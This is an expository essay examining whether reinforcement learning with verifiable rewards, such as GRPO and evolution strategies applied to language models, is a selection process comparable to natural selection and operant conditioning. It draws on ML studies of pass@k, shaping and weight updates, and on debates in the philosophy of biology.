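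Even a successful prediction doesn't prove that a process is selection, because other processes follow the same arithmetic. Raab and colleagues discuss the close connection between the replicator equation and Bayes's rule, the formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence. Suppose someone knows only that one of the model's responses passed and wants to estimate the probability that it included checking. Bayes's rule multiplies the prior probability of 10% by 0.8 and divides by 0.29, which gives 28%. The first round of rejection sampling uses the same calculation, but revising an estimate doesn't change the model. In rejection sampling, 28% is how often the retrained model will include checking, and the frequency rose from 10% because the verifier passed some of the earlier model's responses and failed others.

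## Where candidate responses come from and whether training creates new ones

The growth equations describe what happens to types of response that already exist. A type with a frequency of zero stays at zero, whatever its pass rate. Rad and colleagues note that, under their equation for GRPO, a model with no chance of answering a prompt correctly never gains one. Selection therefore needs a supply of variants, and it isn't obvious how much of that supply exists in a language model before the first reward, or whether training can add to it.

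### What supplies the variation

Candidate responses vary because tokens are drawn at random, with probabilities shaped by pretraining. A model can start on 487 + 356 by rounding 487 up to 500 because pretraining on texts in which people do this made similar openings more probable.

Without pretraining, there would be almost nothing to reward. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens, and a program that picked tokens with equal probability would practically never write a correct solution. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, contrast this reliance on pretraining with game-playing systems such as AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go from scratch. They call pretraining a "double-edged sword" because it makes rewards possible to find but also confines the search, since responses far from what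 pretraining favors are mostly nonsense and fail.

A rat in a box doesn't move at random either. It sniffs, rears up and puts its paws on things, which makes an accidental lever press fairly likely. Natural selection gave the rat this repertoire, whereas a base model gets its repertoire from supervised next-token training, which is instruction by Jerne's criterion. This difference probably doesn't prevent sample-and-reinforce training from counting as selection. Hull and colleagues' conditions concern what happens to variants once they exist, and don't require that earlier selection produced them.

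Whether the variation is blind depends on what "blind" means. Biologists usually call mutations random with respect to fitness, meaning that a mutation is no more likely to occur because it would help. A base model's responses are not blind in this sense, since two of the eight answers to the sum were correct, a far higher share than among random strings of digits. The responses are blind in Barto and Dietterich's weaker sense, which requires only that nobody could know the outcome in advance. The same policy generated the two correct answers and the six wrong ones, with no verdict to guide it.

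The weaker sense seems to be enough for selection, since the verifier still affects which responses are reinforced whenever some fail. But the bias affects how much selection explains. If 95% of a model's responses were correct before the first update, pretraining would account for most of the final accuracy.

### Loss of variety

Selection tends to reduce the variation it works on. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) sampled 32 responses per question from models before and after RLVR and measured the entropy of the final answers, which reflects how widely they vary. In one long-trained model, average accuracy rose from 54.5% to 65.4%, and answer entropy fell from 1.30 to 0.66. Part of this fall follows from the higher accuracy, because correct responses to a question with one right answer all give the same answer. The entropy of individual token choices rose slightly,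 so the wording can stay varied while the answers converge.

Raising the sampling temperature does not fully restore what a model loses in training. Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's temperature until its outputs were as random as the base model's, but it still solved fewer problems than the base model when both had many attempts. Training had apparently made particular solutions rarer, as well as making the model's outputs less varied overall.

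Some researchers have tried to protect the rare choices directly. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that GRPO gradually eliminates improbable words such as "wait" and "perhaps", which can send a response in a new direction. Rewarding randomness in general made training collapse sooner, because it also made words such as "cost" more likely in places where they made no sense.

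Their remedy relies on useful rare tokens being, on average, somewhat more probable than useless ones. At each position, it discards every token with less than 2% of the top token's probability and redistributes the discarded probability among the rest. It then adds a penalty for making the remaining tokens much less probable. The penalty applies only when the sampled token is among the least probable in the batch, survived the filter, and occurred in a response that the update is making less likely. A 14-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 60.2% on five mathematics benchmarks, 2.7 percentage points above the best earlier method, and a larger model trained stably for 3,000 steps.

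Pigeons can learn to vary their behavior when varying it earns them food. In *Variability Is an Operant* (1985), Page and Neuringer had pigeons peck eight times per trial on two keys, which allows 256 sequences. Food came only if the sequence differed from those on the previous 50 trials. The birds varied their sequences widely and earned food on most trials. Choosing keys at random would succeed about 82% of the time. When food came equally often regardless of the sequence, the pigeons repeated themselves much more.

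An ordinary verifier resembles the second arrangement in that it rewards the hundredth repetition of a method as much as a new method. Huang and colleagues' penalty slows the loss of rare tokens, but it doesn't reward a response for being different. Lochab and colleagues give extra weight to underrepresented correct responses, which is closer to what Page and Neuringer did, because a correct response gains from being unusual.

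### The support limit and shaping

The set of responses to which a model gives any probability is called its support. Strictly speaking, the support of a language model excludes almost nothing. Wu and colleagues note that the softmax gives every token some probability, so every text that the generation rules permit has some chance of appearing. What limits training in practice is the number of samples. If a model solves a problem with probability s, the chance that n samples contain at least one success is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ:

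| Success rate | 8 samples | 64 samples | 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 57% | 99.9% | nearly 100% |
| 0.01 | 8% | 47% | nearly 100% |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 6% | 64% |
| 0.0001 | 0.08% | 0.6% | 10% |

At a success rate of 0.001, a group of 64 responses contains no success 94% of the time, and GRPO then learns nothing from the rewards. With a thousand such problems, it could still learn from the roughly 60 that produce a success in each pass. At much lower success rates, the rewards provide almost no training signal.

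Suppose the difficult solution has two steps. The model gets the first step right in 10% of its responses and completes the second in 1% of those, which gives the overall rate of 0.001. If the developer rewards the first step by itself, 64 samples almost always contain at least one response to reward, and they contain about six on average. Say training raises the success rate on the first step to 90%. Even if the second step is as hard as before, the full solution now appears in 0.9% of responses, and the chance that 64 samples contain one rises from 6% to 44%. The developer can then reward only the full solution.

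Psychologists call this shaping. It doesn't have to depend on a trainer's eye, since Pear and Legris automated it in *Shaping by Automated Tracking of an Arbitrary Operant Response* (1987). A computer used two video cameras to follow a pigeon's head and delivered food when the head entered an invisible sphere in the chamber. The sphere started large enough for the pigeon to enter by chance, then shrank as training went on. By the end, the pigeon was putting its head in a small region that it would seldom have visited otherwise.

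The closest counterpart in language models comes from Sun, Cao and colleagues' *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025). They designed new puzzles inspired by *Manufactoria*, a 2010 game about sorting robots by the colored tape they carry, and invented a small programming language for the solutions. A four-billion-parameter model already trained to follow instructions solved none of the test puzzles in one family, even with 128 attempts at each. Ordinary GRPO, which rewarded only programs that passed every test, made no progress.

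Sun and colleagues then rewarded the model for the fraction of tests a program passed. The score rose for about 100 steps and leveled off, but hardly any programs were fully correct. They then switched back to all-or-nothing rewards. For about 450 steps fewer than 1% of programs were fully correct, and then the success rate climbed abruptly to nearly 100%. Partial credit had moved the model to where it sometimes produced complete solutions, though it had not taught the model the solution. Each step used 768 responses, so even a success rate of 0.5% would have supplied about four correct programs per step.

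Easier puzzles could replace partial credit, but only if they were the right kind. The target puzzles required the model to detect a pattern of colors. Practice on other pattern puzzles led to near-complete success, while practice on equally difficult puzzles about reading colors as binary numbers did not. On a harder family of puzzles, partial credit also failed, and the model never produced a correct program. In Pear and Legris's experiment, the large sphere contained the small one, so every visit to the small sphere was also a visit to the large one. Practice on an easier puzzle, by contrast, may not make the solution to a harder one more likely.

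### The dispute over new abilities

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR gives a model abilities it lacked or only makes existing ones more reliable. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. If training only raises the frequency of correct responses the model could already produce, pass@1 should rise while pass@k for a large k stays the same.

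Yue and colleagues found that it often falls. They compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models won with one attempt, and the untrained ones caught up and usually overtook them with tens or hundreds. The pattern is clear in a seven-billion-parameter base model that they trained with GRPO and tested on 821 competition problems:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
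|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

With repeated sampling, a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME. Its reinforcement-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Because so many attempts could produce correct answers by luck, Yue and colleagues read the correct responses to the hardest solvable problems in one set of school mathematics. For 24 of the 25 problems, the base model had produced at least one correct response with valid reasoning. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's solutions outperformed the base model at every number of attempts tested.

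This narrowing doesn't always happen. Yue and colleagues also compared six algorithms on the competition problems, and three of them matched the base model's 69.1% at pass@256 or exceeded it by less than one percentage point. Gains that small give no sign of substantial new ability either.

Liu, Diao and colleagues replied in *ProRL* (2025) that most runs were too short. Their long GRPO run used a KL penalty and periodically replaced the reference model with a more recent one. They reported that it solved some problems that the starting model had failed despite extensive sampling. *Scaling Up RL*, a related report from the same year, describes gains from this kind of training, including 54.8% on logic puzzles and 14.7% on mathematics. It started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model already trained on another model's reasoning, so the comparison isn't with a base model in the strict sense.

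Wu and colleagues tested the ProRL models with up to 16,384 attempts per question. The second version solved 48 questions that the starting model never did, and failed 175 that the starting model had solved. Some of these differences must be due to chance, because a model that solves a question about once in several thousand attempts may or may not solve it in a given test. But chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses. Training still brought large practical gains. On a graph-coloring task, the trained model got 96% right at the first attempt and the starting model 12%, though both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On three other tasks, the trained model kept its lead at the largest number of attempts tested, which supports ProRL's claim for those tasks.

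The evidence from 2026 on longer training is also mixed. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got right only after training. The untrained model solved all 29 within 64 samples, and on average 23.5% of its attempts were correct. But training for 2,000 steps past an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, even with scoring that was lenient about format. The paper describes this as a modest gain in reasoning.

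Curricula can produce larger gains, but they may add material from outside the model. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) first sampled each problem up to 256 times to find those a model could barely solve or could not solve. They then trained the model on a teacher's worked solutions to about twenty of these problems, applied GRPO, and repeated the cycle three times. Across five models, pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points on average, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5.

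Of 538 cases in which a model had failed a test problem 256 times, 226 became solvable. But the number of unsolved cases fell only to 350, so 38 cases that were solvable before must have become unsolved. Cai and colleagues credit the teacher with introducing the new patterns and GRPO with making them reliable. If that is right, the important variation came from instruction, and selection then acted on it.

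The answer also depends on how researchers compare trained and untrained models. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) warn that some comparisons allow the trained model more attempts than the untrained one, and that benchmark problems may have leaked into the training data. If so, an untrained model could appear to solve problems whose answers it has memorized. They also report that RLVR's gains often look larger when a response must contain valid reasoning as well as the right answer.

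### Composing known steps

Tasks that researchers design themselves avoid some of these problems. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, pretrained a small model from scratch on strings of symbols. In their artificial grammar, one rule might shorten "ae" to "c" and another might shorten "bc" to "a". During pretraining, the model saw only sequences of such single steps. In the RLVR stage, it had to reduce a long string to one symbol, and it got a reward only for reaching the right symbol in the required format. On the harder problems, the step-by-step solution exceeded the 256-token limit.

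With 1,024 attempts per problem, the pretrained model solved 62.5% of the problems at the easiest of five levels and none at the two hardest. After GRPO, the model solved problems at those two levels with 16 attempts. It did this by merging steps, such as replacing "bae" with "a" in one step, which combines the two rules above. Merged steps began to spread after about 5,000 updates and became more common than single steps at around 12,500. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning on the same prompts improved faster at first but then leveled off.

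This is consistent with the support limit because the training problems came only from the three easiest levels, where some responses succeeded, and the shortcuts learned there also worked on the harder levels. The range of difficulty served the same purpose as the shrinking sphere in the pigeon's training.

Whether the model learned to merge steps also depended on pretraining. When Abdulsalam and colleagues made reductions less likely to follow one another in the pretraining data, merged steps never became common, even when the total number of reductions stayed the same. The model needed pretraining data with chains of reductions, not just individual ones.

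Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, showed a similar result when simplifying logic circuits. After supervised training on single steps, it rarely solved circuits whose step-by-step solutions were too long, even with 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved between 4 and 27 of 40 such circuits at each of four levels with 16 attempts, always using at least one valid merged step. Researchers also tested nine circuits for a shortcut that the training had never required, and the model used it correctly on seven, which a memorized string could not explain.

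Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, reached a more skeptical conclusion. They disguised arithmetic with arbitrary symbols and taught versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model to work forward from the input, backward from the result, or either way at random. Each method suits a different type of problem. After GRPO on longer problems, the models taught one method leveled off at about 50% to 60% and did not develop the other method, while the model taught both exceeded 95% because it learned when to use each.

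In another experiment, the model had to solve several small problems in a row, using each answer in the next. When its supervised examples included chains of two problems, GRPO taught it to solve chains of three to five. Without those examples it made no progress, although it could solve each problem separately. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that this is in tension with *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), in which Lifan Yuan and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has.

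The results may conflict less than they seem to. Krishnamurthy and colleagues began reinforcement with chains of three, and with eight responses per prompt, many groups may have contained no successful response. When *Composition-RL* (2026) used two-part problems in the reinforcement stage, a four-billion-parameter model reached 69.4% accuracy on three-part problems, compared with 40.3% after training on the ordinary problems. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also found that training on combined tasks transfers better to the separate skills than training on the separate skills transfers to combined tasks.

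Training only on separate skills gives less consistent results. On mathematics problems, models in *OMEGA* (2025) mastered two skills separately but usually failed when a problem needed both. Sun and colleagues used the same kind of training on programs that simulate bouncing balls, and success on some unseen combinations rose from near zero to between 60% and 70%. They suggest that programs are easier to combine because their parts can be merged, whereas a mathematics problem may need a new idea. The shape of the combination also matters. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) used a game in which models combine given numbers to reach a target. The models learned expressions that divided the work evenly before they learned deep, lopsided ones.

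As of late 2026, the two sides' findings conflict less than their papers' titles suggest. On standard benchmarks, RLVR mostly makes a model more reliable at finding solutions that the starting model would also have found given many samples, and the trained model often loses some of the rarest ones. On tasks with a suitable range of difficulty or partial credit, RLVR can lead a model to solutions that the starting model practically never produces, by combining steps that the model already has. Evidence for entirely new kinds of step is weak. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw none, and the scores of Sun and colleagues' models stayed near zero on simulations that required a different approach. The pass@k comparisons used models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they don't settle what much larger training runs can do.

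### One burst or repeated cycles

Hull and colleagues' definition of selection requires repeated cycles of variation, interaction and replication. A single round of variation followed by sorting would not meet it, however strict the sorting. The immune system, for example, starts with a large stock of antibodies, but the cells that match an invader mutate as they multiply, and further selection among the mutants produces a better match than any in the original stock.

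A pass@k comparison can be read as comparing k samples drawn at once from the starting model with the product of many training cycles. On the AIME problems, hundreds of updates produced nothing that was not also in one large set of samples from the base model, so sorting those samples could have achieved the same result as the cyclical process. The cycles clearly achieved more in Abdulsalam and colleagues' grammar, where 16 samples after training solved problems that 1,024 samples before it had not. New merged steps kept appearing throughout the training, most often around update 10,000, and the later model mostly reused ones it had found earlier.

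Philosophers of biology have argued about a related question, whether natural selection explains why individuals have the traits they do. In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), Elliott Sober imagined a classroom that admits only children who can read at a certain level. The admission rule explains why everyone in the room reads at that level, but not why any particular child does, which depends on the child's own history. Sober thought that natural selection similarly explains why a population consists of individuals with a trait, but not why those individuals have it.

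Karen Neander objected in *What Does Natural Selection Explain? Correction to Sober* (1988) that this leaves out cumulative selection. A complex trait needs many changes, each building on earlier ones. When selection spreads the first change, the second is more likely to occur in an individual that already has the first. Selection therefore helps explain why the complete trait arose at all. Sober's point about particular individuals can still be true, because Neander's point is about how the trait originated in the population.

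The two-step problem shows when Neander's argument applies to language models. Rewarding the first step made the complete solution nine times as frequent before anyone had rewarded a complete solution. If the verifier had rewarded only complete solutions, and the model had no easier problems to learn from, selection could only have spread a solution that arose by chance. Sun and colleagues' puzzles come close to testing this. The same starting model made no progress with all-or-nothing rewards alone, but reached nearly complete success with them after a period of partial credit. The earlier rewards therefore help explain why correct programs first appeared, as well as why they later became common.

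## What the weight update keeps and whether that counts as replication

Earlier rewards can affect later responses only if training carries something over from one cycle to the next. In biological evolution, organisms pass copies of their genes to their offspring. Most sample-and-reinforce training does not copy responses, and some critics of Skinner's thesis argue that a process without copying is not selection.

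GRPO updates the model to raise the probability of the response that solved 487 + 356 by rounding 487 up to 500. After the update, the software can delete the response's text. The model still has the same number of weights, with slightly different values.

The model also uses those weights to write every other response. An update that makes rounding more likely for 487 + 356 will probably make it more likely for 489 + 273 too, and it may slightly change how the model writes a poem. Biological reproduction differs in this respect, since a rabbit that breeds successfully doesn't alter the coats of unrelated rabbits.

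### How each weight gets its change

The update requires the gradient of the response's log-probability, which has one number for each weight. Backpropagation computes this gradient by applying the chain rule of calculus from the end of the model's computation back to the beginning.

Suppose the model gave the token "500" a probability of 0.05 when it sampled it. In its last step, the model computes a score for every token by multiplying internal values by weights and adding the results, then converts the scores to probabilities. If one of these internal values is 2, adding 0.01 to its weight in the score for "500" raises that score by 0.02. The log-probability of "500" then rises by 0.02 × (1 − 0.05), or 0.019, so the gradient for this weight is 0.019 / 0.01, or 1.9. If another internal value is −1, the gradient for its weight is −0.95, and the update lowers that weight.

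The internal values depend on weights earlier in the network. Backpropagation calculates how the log-probability changes with each internal value and how that value changes with each earlier weight, and multiplies the two. Repeating this layer by layer determines the direction and size of each weight's change.

At the level of the weights, training looks like instruction by Jerne's criterion. Before the verifier ran, there were eight different responses but only one set of weights. Nobody tried a higher and a lower value for the weight in the example and kept the better one.

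The verifier, however, returned only one mark for the whole response. It didn't supply the directions of the weight changes, which are those that make this particular text more probable. A correct response therefore serves as a training target, as a textbook solution does in supervised training. The verifier selects which of the model's own responses become targets, and backpropagation fits the weights to them. This favors the view that any selection takes place among whole responses.

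### Which weights change

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared the weights of a range of published models before and after training. They counted a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, while supervised training left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

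| Training | Whose text | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO (DeepSeek-R1-Zero) | The model's own | 86.0% |
| GRPO (DeepSeekMath 7B) | The model's own | 68.5% |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, one round | The model's own | 91.2% |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, repeated | The model's own | 69.4% |
| Supervised training (Llama 3.1 8B) | Unlike the model's own | 6.8% |
| DPO (Zephyr 7B) | Unlike the model's own | 7.7% |

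The changed weights lay in nearly every part of the network, and they seem to have been the only ones that needed to change. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated two training runs while freezing every weight that had not changed the first time. The new models did at least as well on the tests as the originals, and every weight ended within 0.0001 of its value in the original run.

Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that how many weights change depends mainly on how close the training text is to what the model already writes, since familiar text requires little change. In the table, rejection-sampling fine-tuning changes few weights when the text is the model's own, even though it uses the supervised formula. DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses, changes most of the weights when the text is unfamiliar. These results suggest that when few weights change, the reason is familiar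 text rather than training selecting a small winning set of weights.

Rounding also contributes. Developers usually store weights in a 16-bit format that cannot register a change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight's size. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), this makes the learning rate the main influence on how many stored weights change. A weight of 0.02, for example, has to move by about 0.00008 before its stored value changes. At a learning rate of 0.000001, the usual software moves a weight by roughly that amount per step, so the change would take around 80 steps in the same direction. The software often keeps a more precise copy in which small changes add up, but the model generates its next responses with the rounded weights. Part of a reward's effect can therefore leave behavior unchanged until later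 updates add to it.

GRPO became unstable in that paper's experiments at learning rates above about five millionths, and supervised training typically uses higher rates than reinforcement learning. Comparisons between published models therefore can't fully separate the effect of the text from the effect of the learning rate. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) argues that rounding only exaggerates a real difference. It found that RLVR changed the weights that dominate the largest components of each layer less often than expected by chance.

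Repeated training runs change only some of the same weights. In Mukherjee and colleagues' experiments, two runs that differed only in their random seed shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with 37% expected by chance. But *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that different models trained by reinforcement learning, unlike supervised models, do not move in shared directions and instead seem to find separate shortcuts at random. Both findings can be true, since two runs can change the same weight in opposite directions. Together they make it hard to identify any set of weights as what a rewarded response has passed on.

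### The objection that nothing replicates

Operant theory has the same problem, because a rat's first lever press does not produce the second in the way a parent produces a child. Hull and colleagues grant that operant behavior would not count as selection if selection required differing copies to exist at the same time, since an animal makes one response after another. But they argue that it is enough for the changed nervous system to carry the behavior over to later responses.

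Tonneau and Sokolowski (2001), in *Is operant selectionism coherent?*, rejected this defense, objecting that the supposed replicators do not replicate and that the process looks more like directed mutation than natural selection. Tonneau (2016) gives the argument in more detail in *Reforçamento Operante e Seleção Natural*, starting from the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for selection: the members of a population vary, they reproduce, their offspring inherit the varying traits, and those traits affect how many offspring each member has.

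Suppose a pigeon does A, B and C in a mixed order, gets food after an A, and then does A ten times in a row. Tonneau thinks we can't tell empirically whether the run of ten is selection or just a lack of variation, because both would appear in a single stream of behavior. In a population of animals, the variants live side by side, so a biologist can count the offspring of each.

This objection fails against GRPO, because the variants do exist at the same time, although they aren't copies of one another. The model writes all eight responses to the sum from the same weights, and none of them affects another. No animal can do this, because each response and its consequence change the animal that makes the next one. Before updating the weights, the developer can measure how much the responses vary and how often each method passes. If the updated model rounds up ten times in a row, the developer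 can freeze its weights and sample a thousand more responses to see how strongly it favors rounding.

Tonneau's objection about reproduction is harder to answer. Red birds would have chicks even if natural selection did not favor red, and those chicks would not exist without their parents. But an unreinforced lever press seems to make no difference to whether the rat presses again. Likewise, in GRPO a response affects its successors only when the rewards for the sampled responses differ. If all eight responses pass, the rewards produce no update, and the next model is the same as if the developer had never sampled them.

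Methods that restart from the base model in each round, such as STaR, come closer to reproduction. Suppose the verifier breaks after the fourth round and accepts everything. The developer then trains the base model on all of the latest model's responses, and the result still resembles the latest model. Without those responses, the base model would stay unchanged. The responses therefore transmit behavior even without selection, as Tonneau's objection requires of a parent.

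Another of Tonneau's examples is an animal that is fed for responding in one situation but not in another. Its responses can disappear completely in the second situation and return as soon as the first one does, whereas an extinct species would not reappear because its habitat had recovered. Like the animal's responses, a model's habit of rounding 487 up to 500 is absent while it writes a poem but may return as soon as somebody asks for the sum.

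Defenders of the analogy reply that reinforcement selects relations between stimuli and responses, and that these relations persist when the response isn't occurring. Tonneau objects that selection would then act on potential entities instead of real ones. This is less of a problem for language models, because the weights fix an exact probability for each response to a prompt. A developer can calculate that probability without the model ever writing the response, but the probability still doesn't make copies of itself.

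Tonneau doesn't think looking inside the nervous system helps either. A network with 10 neurons and 25 connections still has the same number of each after reinforcement. The connections have changed permanently, but they have not left more or fewer descendants. Tonneau therefore compares reinforcement to directed mutation, in which changes arise *because* they would be useful. Whether the comparison fits animals depends on what reinforcement does in the brain, which is partly conjecture, but it is a fair description of a language model's weight update, because backpropagation calculates each change from its expected effect.

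Hull and Glenn (2005), in *Multiply concurrent replication*, still treated operant learning as a selection process but conceded that it poses "more serious problems" than genes or the immune system. If a lasting change in the source of responses counts as replication, GRPO satisfies their definition and is at least as good a case as operant learning in the rat. Neither qualifies if replication means that one response makes another, and the best candidate is then training that passes texts from round to round.

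### Selection without copying

*Selectionist and evolutionary approaches to brain function* (Fernando, Szathmáry and Husbands, 2012) attributes much of this dispute to the use of "selection" in two senses. In the general sense that George Price proposed, selection occurs when the amounts of different things change in a way that depends on their properties. Price gave the example of beakers holding solutions of different strengths. If weak solutions are less likely to be included in the next set of beakers, that is selection for strength, even though the solutions have no offspring. He thought that even choosing a radio station by turning a dial counted as selection.

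Darwinian evolution also requires a unit of evolution. Fernando and colleagues use the biologist John Maynard Smith's definition, an entity that multiplies and passes on its traits, sometimes with variation. Fire multiplies, but a new fire doesn't inherit differences from the fire that started it, so fire doesn't evolve.

Fernando and colleagues use the definition to assess theories that describe the brain as Darwinian. In Gerald Edelman's theory, for example, groups of neurons that respond well to a stimulus develop stronger connections. The groups gain or lose influence but do not multiply, so the process is selectionist but not Darwinian. They also say that reinforcement learning formally agrees with selection dynamics, which is a weaker claim than saying it contains Darwinian units.

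Sample-and-reinforce training fits the selectionist description well. Discarding six of the eight responses to the sum is selection in the ordinary sense of picking from a set, and the update then changes how probable the different kinds of response are. But the update doesn't copy correct responses. Suppose one response in 64 solved a hard problem. If that response were a Darwinian unit, slightly altered copies of it would fill part of the next batch. In GRPO, the model writes the next batch from scratch with a slightly better chance of success. Since Fernando and colleagues consider Darwinian units the most powerful means of search when good solutions are sparse, the lack of copying may be a practical handicap.

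The selectionist label can also become too broad. Fernando and colleagues quote Francis Crick, who said of Edelman's theory that if strengthening connections is selection, the description covers "almost all theories of neural nets". Supervised next-token training also strengthens connections, so strengthening can't be what sets RLVR apart.

In *The non-Darwinian evolution of behavers and behaviors*, Killeen makes a different criticism, accepting selection by consequences but giving it a smaller role. Killeen starts with microbes, which acquire genes from their surroundings, viruses and each other. In one study Killeen cites, at least 80% of the genes in each of 181 microbial genomes had been transferred this way at some point. Killeen thinks behavior has similar sideways influences. Elements of different acts can recombine, and a context such as the sight of prey can bring on a whole set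 of actions, which reinforcement then fine-tunes.

A trained language model's behavior can have many sources besides its rewards. The merged steps in Abdulsalam and colleagues' grammar combined operations that the model already had. A prompt that asks for a proof elicits a whole style of writing before any reward arrives. A developer who trains one model on another model's solutions brings in material from a different lineage, much as a bacterium takes up foreign DNA. The verifier can still select among responses in all of these cases.

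### Selecting among altered weights

Developers can also train a language model by selecting among changes to its weights. An evolution strategy makes several copies of the model, changes every weight in each copy by a small random amount, and scores the copies on the task. It then adjusts the original model's weights toward the changes that scored well and away from those that scored badly. As *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) explains, this requires only running the altered models, not calculating derivatives. The score can also depend on how a model's answers to different questions relate to each other, such as whether it answers correctly when it has stated that it knows the answer.

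Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used 30 altered copies in each round. If ε_i is the list of random changes in copy i, the update to the weights is

$$\Delta\theta = \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Z_i\,\varepsilon_i$$

where N is the number of copies, α is the learning rate, and Z_i is the copy's score, adjusted for the average and standard deviation as in GRPO. The difference is that GRPO multiplies the adjusted scores by calculated gradients, and the evolution strategy multiplies them by random changes. Each copy always picked its most probable token, so all the variation came from the weights.

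By Jerne's criterion this is selection at the level of the weights, because the altered versions exist before anyone scores them. The copying is also literal, since every round starts with 30 copies of one model. But no altered copy survives intact, because the next model combines the changes from all 30 and subtracts those from low-scoring copies. This subtraction has no obvious counterpart in biology.

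In a similar model from behavior analysis, J. J. McDowell represented possible responses as numbers from 0 to 1,023, with their binary digits as genes. When reinforcement follows a response, similar responses become more likely to be parents of the next generation, which also undergoes recombination and mutation. The model reproduces many quantitative features of reinforced behavior. Tonneau accepts this but argues that the model's units can only be events in the nervous system, because responses themselves do not reproduce. The same objection applies to evolution strategies, because they select among altered models rather than responses.

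Before Qiu and colleagues' work, researchers generally assumed that random changes would be hopeless in a model with billions of weights. Qiu and colleagues tested the method on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. A three-billion-parameter model improved from 10.0% to 60.5%, compared with 32.5% for the better of two versions of GRPO. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, found hardly any difference on the same kind of puzzle with a newer four-billion-parameter model, so the large advantage probably depends on the model and the settings. The weights, however, changed in very different ways:

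| | Evolution strategy | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown accuracy (20.5% before training) | 75.1% | 74.5% |
| Total size of the weight change | 87.3 | 1.0 |
| Weights nearly unchanged | 3.8% | 88.0% |
| General knowledge after training on three more tasks (77.5% before training) | 73.8% | 78.3% |

The total size here is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes. Hoy and colleagues explain the difference by comparing the evolution strategy to a random walk. If the scores carried no information at all, the expected squared size of the change after T rounds would be

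$$\frac{\alpha^2\,T\,d}{N}$$

where d is the number of weights. With 30 copies, 100 rounds, a learning rate of 0.00075 and about four billion weights, this gives a size of about 87, almost exactly what they measured. For the 400 rounds of all four tasks it gives 173, and they measured 173.0. Nearly all of the change was therefore random drift in directions that did not affect the score. The useful part was tiny by comparison but still enough to raise accuracy from 20.5% to 75.1%.

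Drift may explain the loss of general knowledge, since random changes that do no harm to the current task can still damage something else. On a test of following instructions, though, the evolution strategy had raised the model's score by 2.2 percentage points after all four tasks, while GRPO had lowered it by 1.3.

The evolution strategy and GRPO changed the weights in almost perpendicular directions, yet mixtures of the two trained models worked about as well as either one. So similar behavior is not evidence that the weights changed by a similar process. An evolution strategy keeps many random changes that merely happened to be in a high-scoring copy of the model, much as neutral mutations accumulate in a species. GRPO mostly leaves a weight alone if it has little effect on the sampled responses. We would expect this difference if GRPO selects responses but calculates the changes to the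 weights.

### Natural selection as gradient descent

A simple form of natural selection also follows a gradient, which can make the contrast between selection and calculation seem to disappear. In this form, a parent's genome is a list of continuous numbers. The parent splits into two offspring, each with a tiny random mutation, and the fitter one is more likely to survive and become the next parent. Any mutation is as likely as its exact opposite. When mutations are very small, only the part of a mutation that points along the fitness gradient affects survival. The other parts cancel out on average, while mutations that point up the gradient survive more often than those that point down. The average step is therefore in the direction in which fitness rises fastest.

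Stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, also takes small steps that follow a gradient on average. (It is called "descent" because engineers usually minimize an error instead of maximizing fitness.) The two processes are equivalent in this sense if:

- the fitness function stays fixed;
- the genome has a fixed length and continuous values;
- mutations are vanishingly small and equally likely in every direction;
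- the population never exceeds two, and organisms do not exchange genes.

A similar result holds for larger populations if their genes mix thoroughly. Real natural selection doesn't fully meet any of these conditions. DNA is made of discrete units, for example, and an organism's fitness often depends on what the rest of the population is doing. The equivalence also covers only the average direction of a step, not its size or the randomness around it.

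If the equivalence made every use of gradient descent a form of selection, supervised next-token training would be selection too, with the log-probability that the model gives to the textbook solution as its "fitness". RLVR would then be selection only in a sense that applies to nearly all neural network training.

The argument proves that a process with variants and survivors can follow a gradient, but it doesn't prove that every process that follows a gradient has them. A ball rolling downhill follows the slope of the ground without competing against other balls. In ordinary supervised training, the software calculates one change to one set of weights, so there are no variant models to select among.

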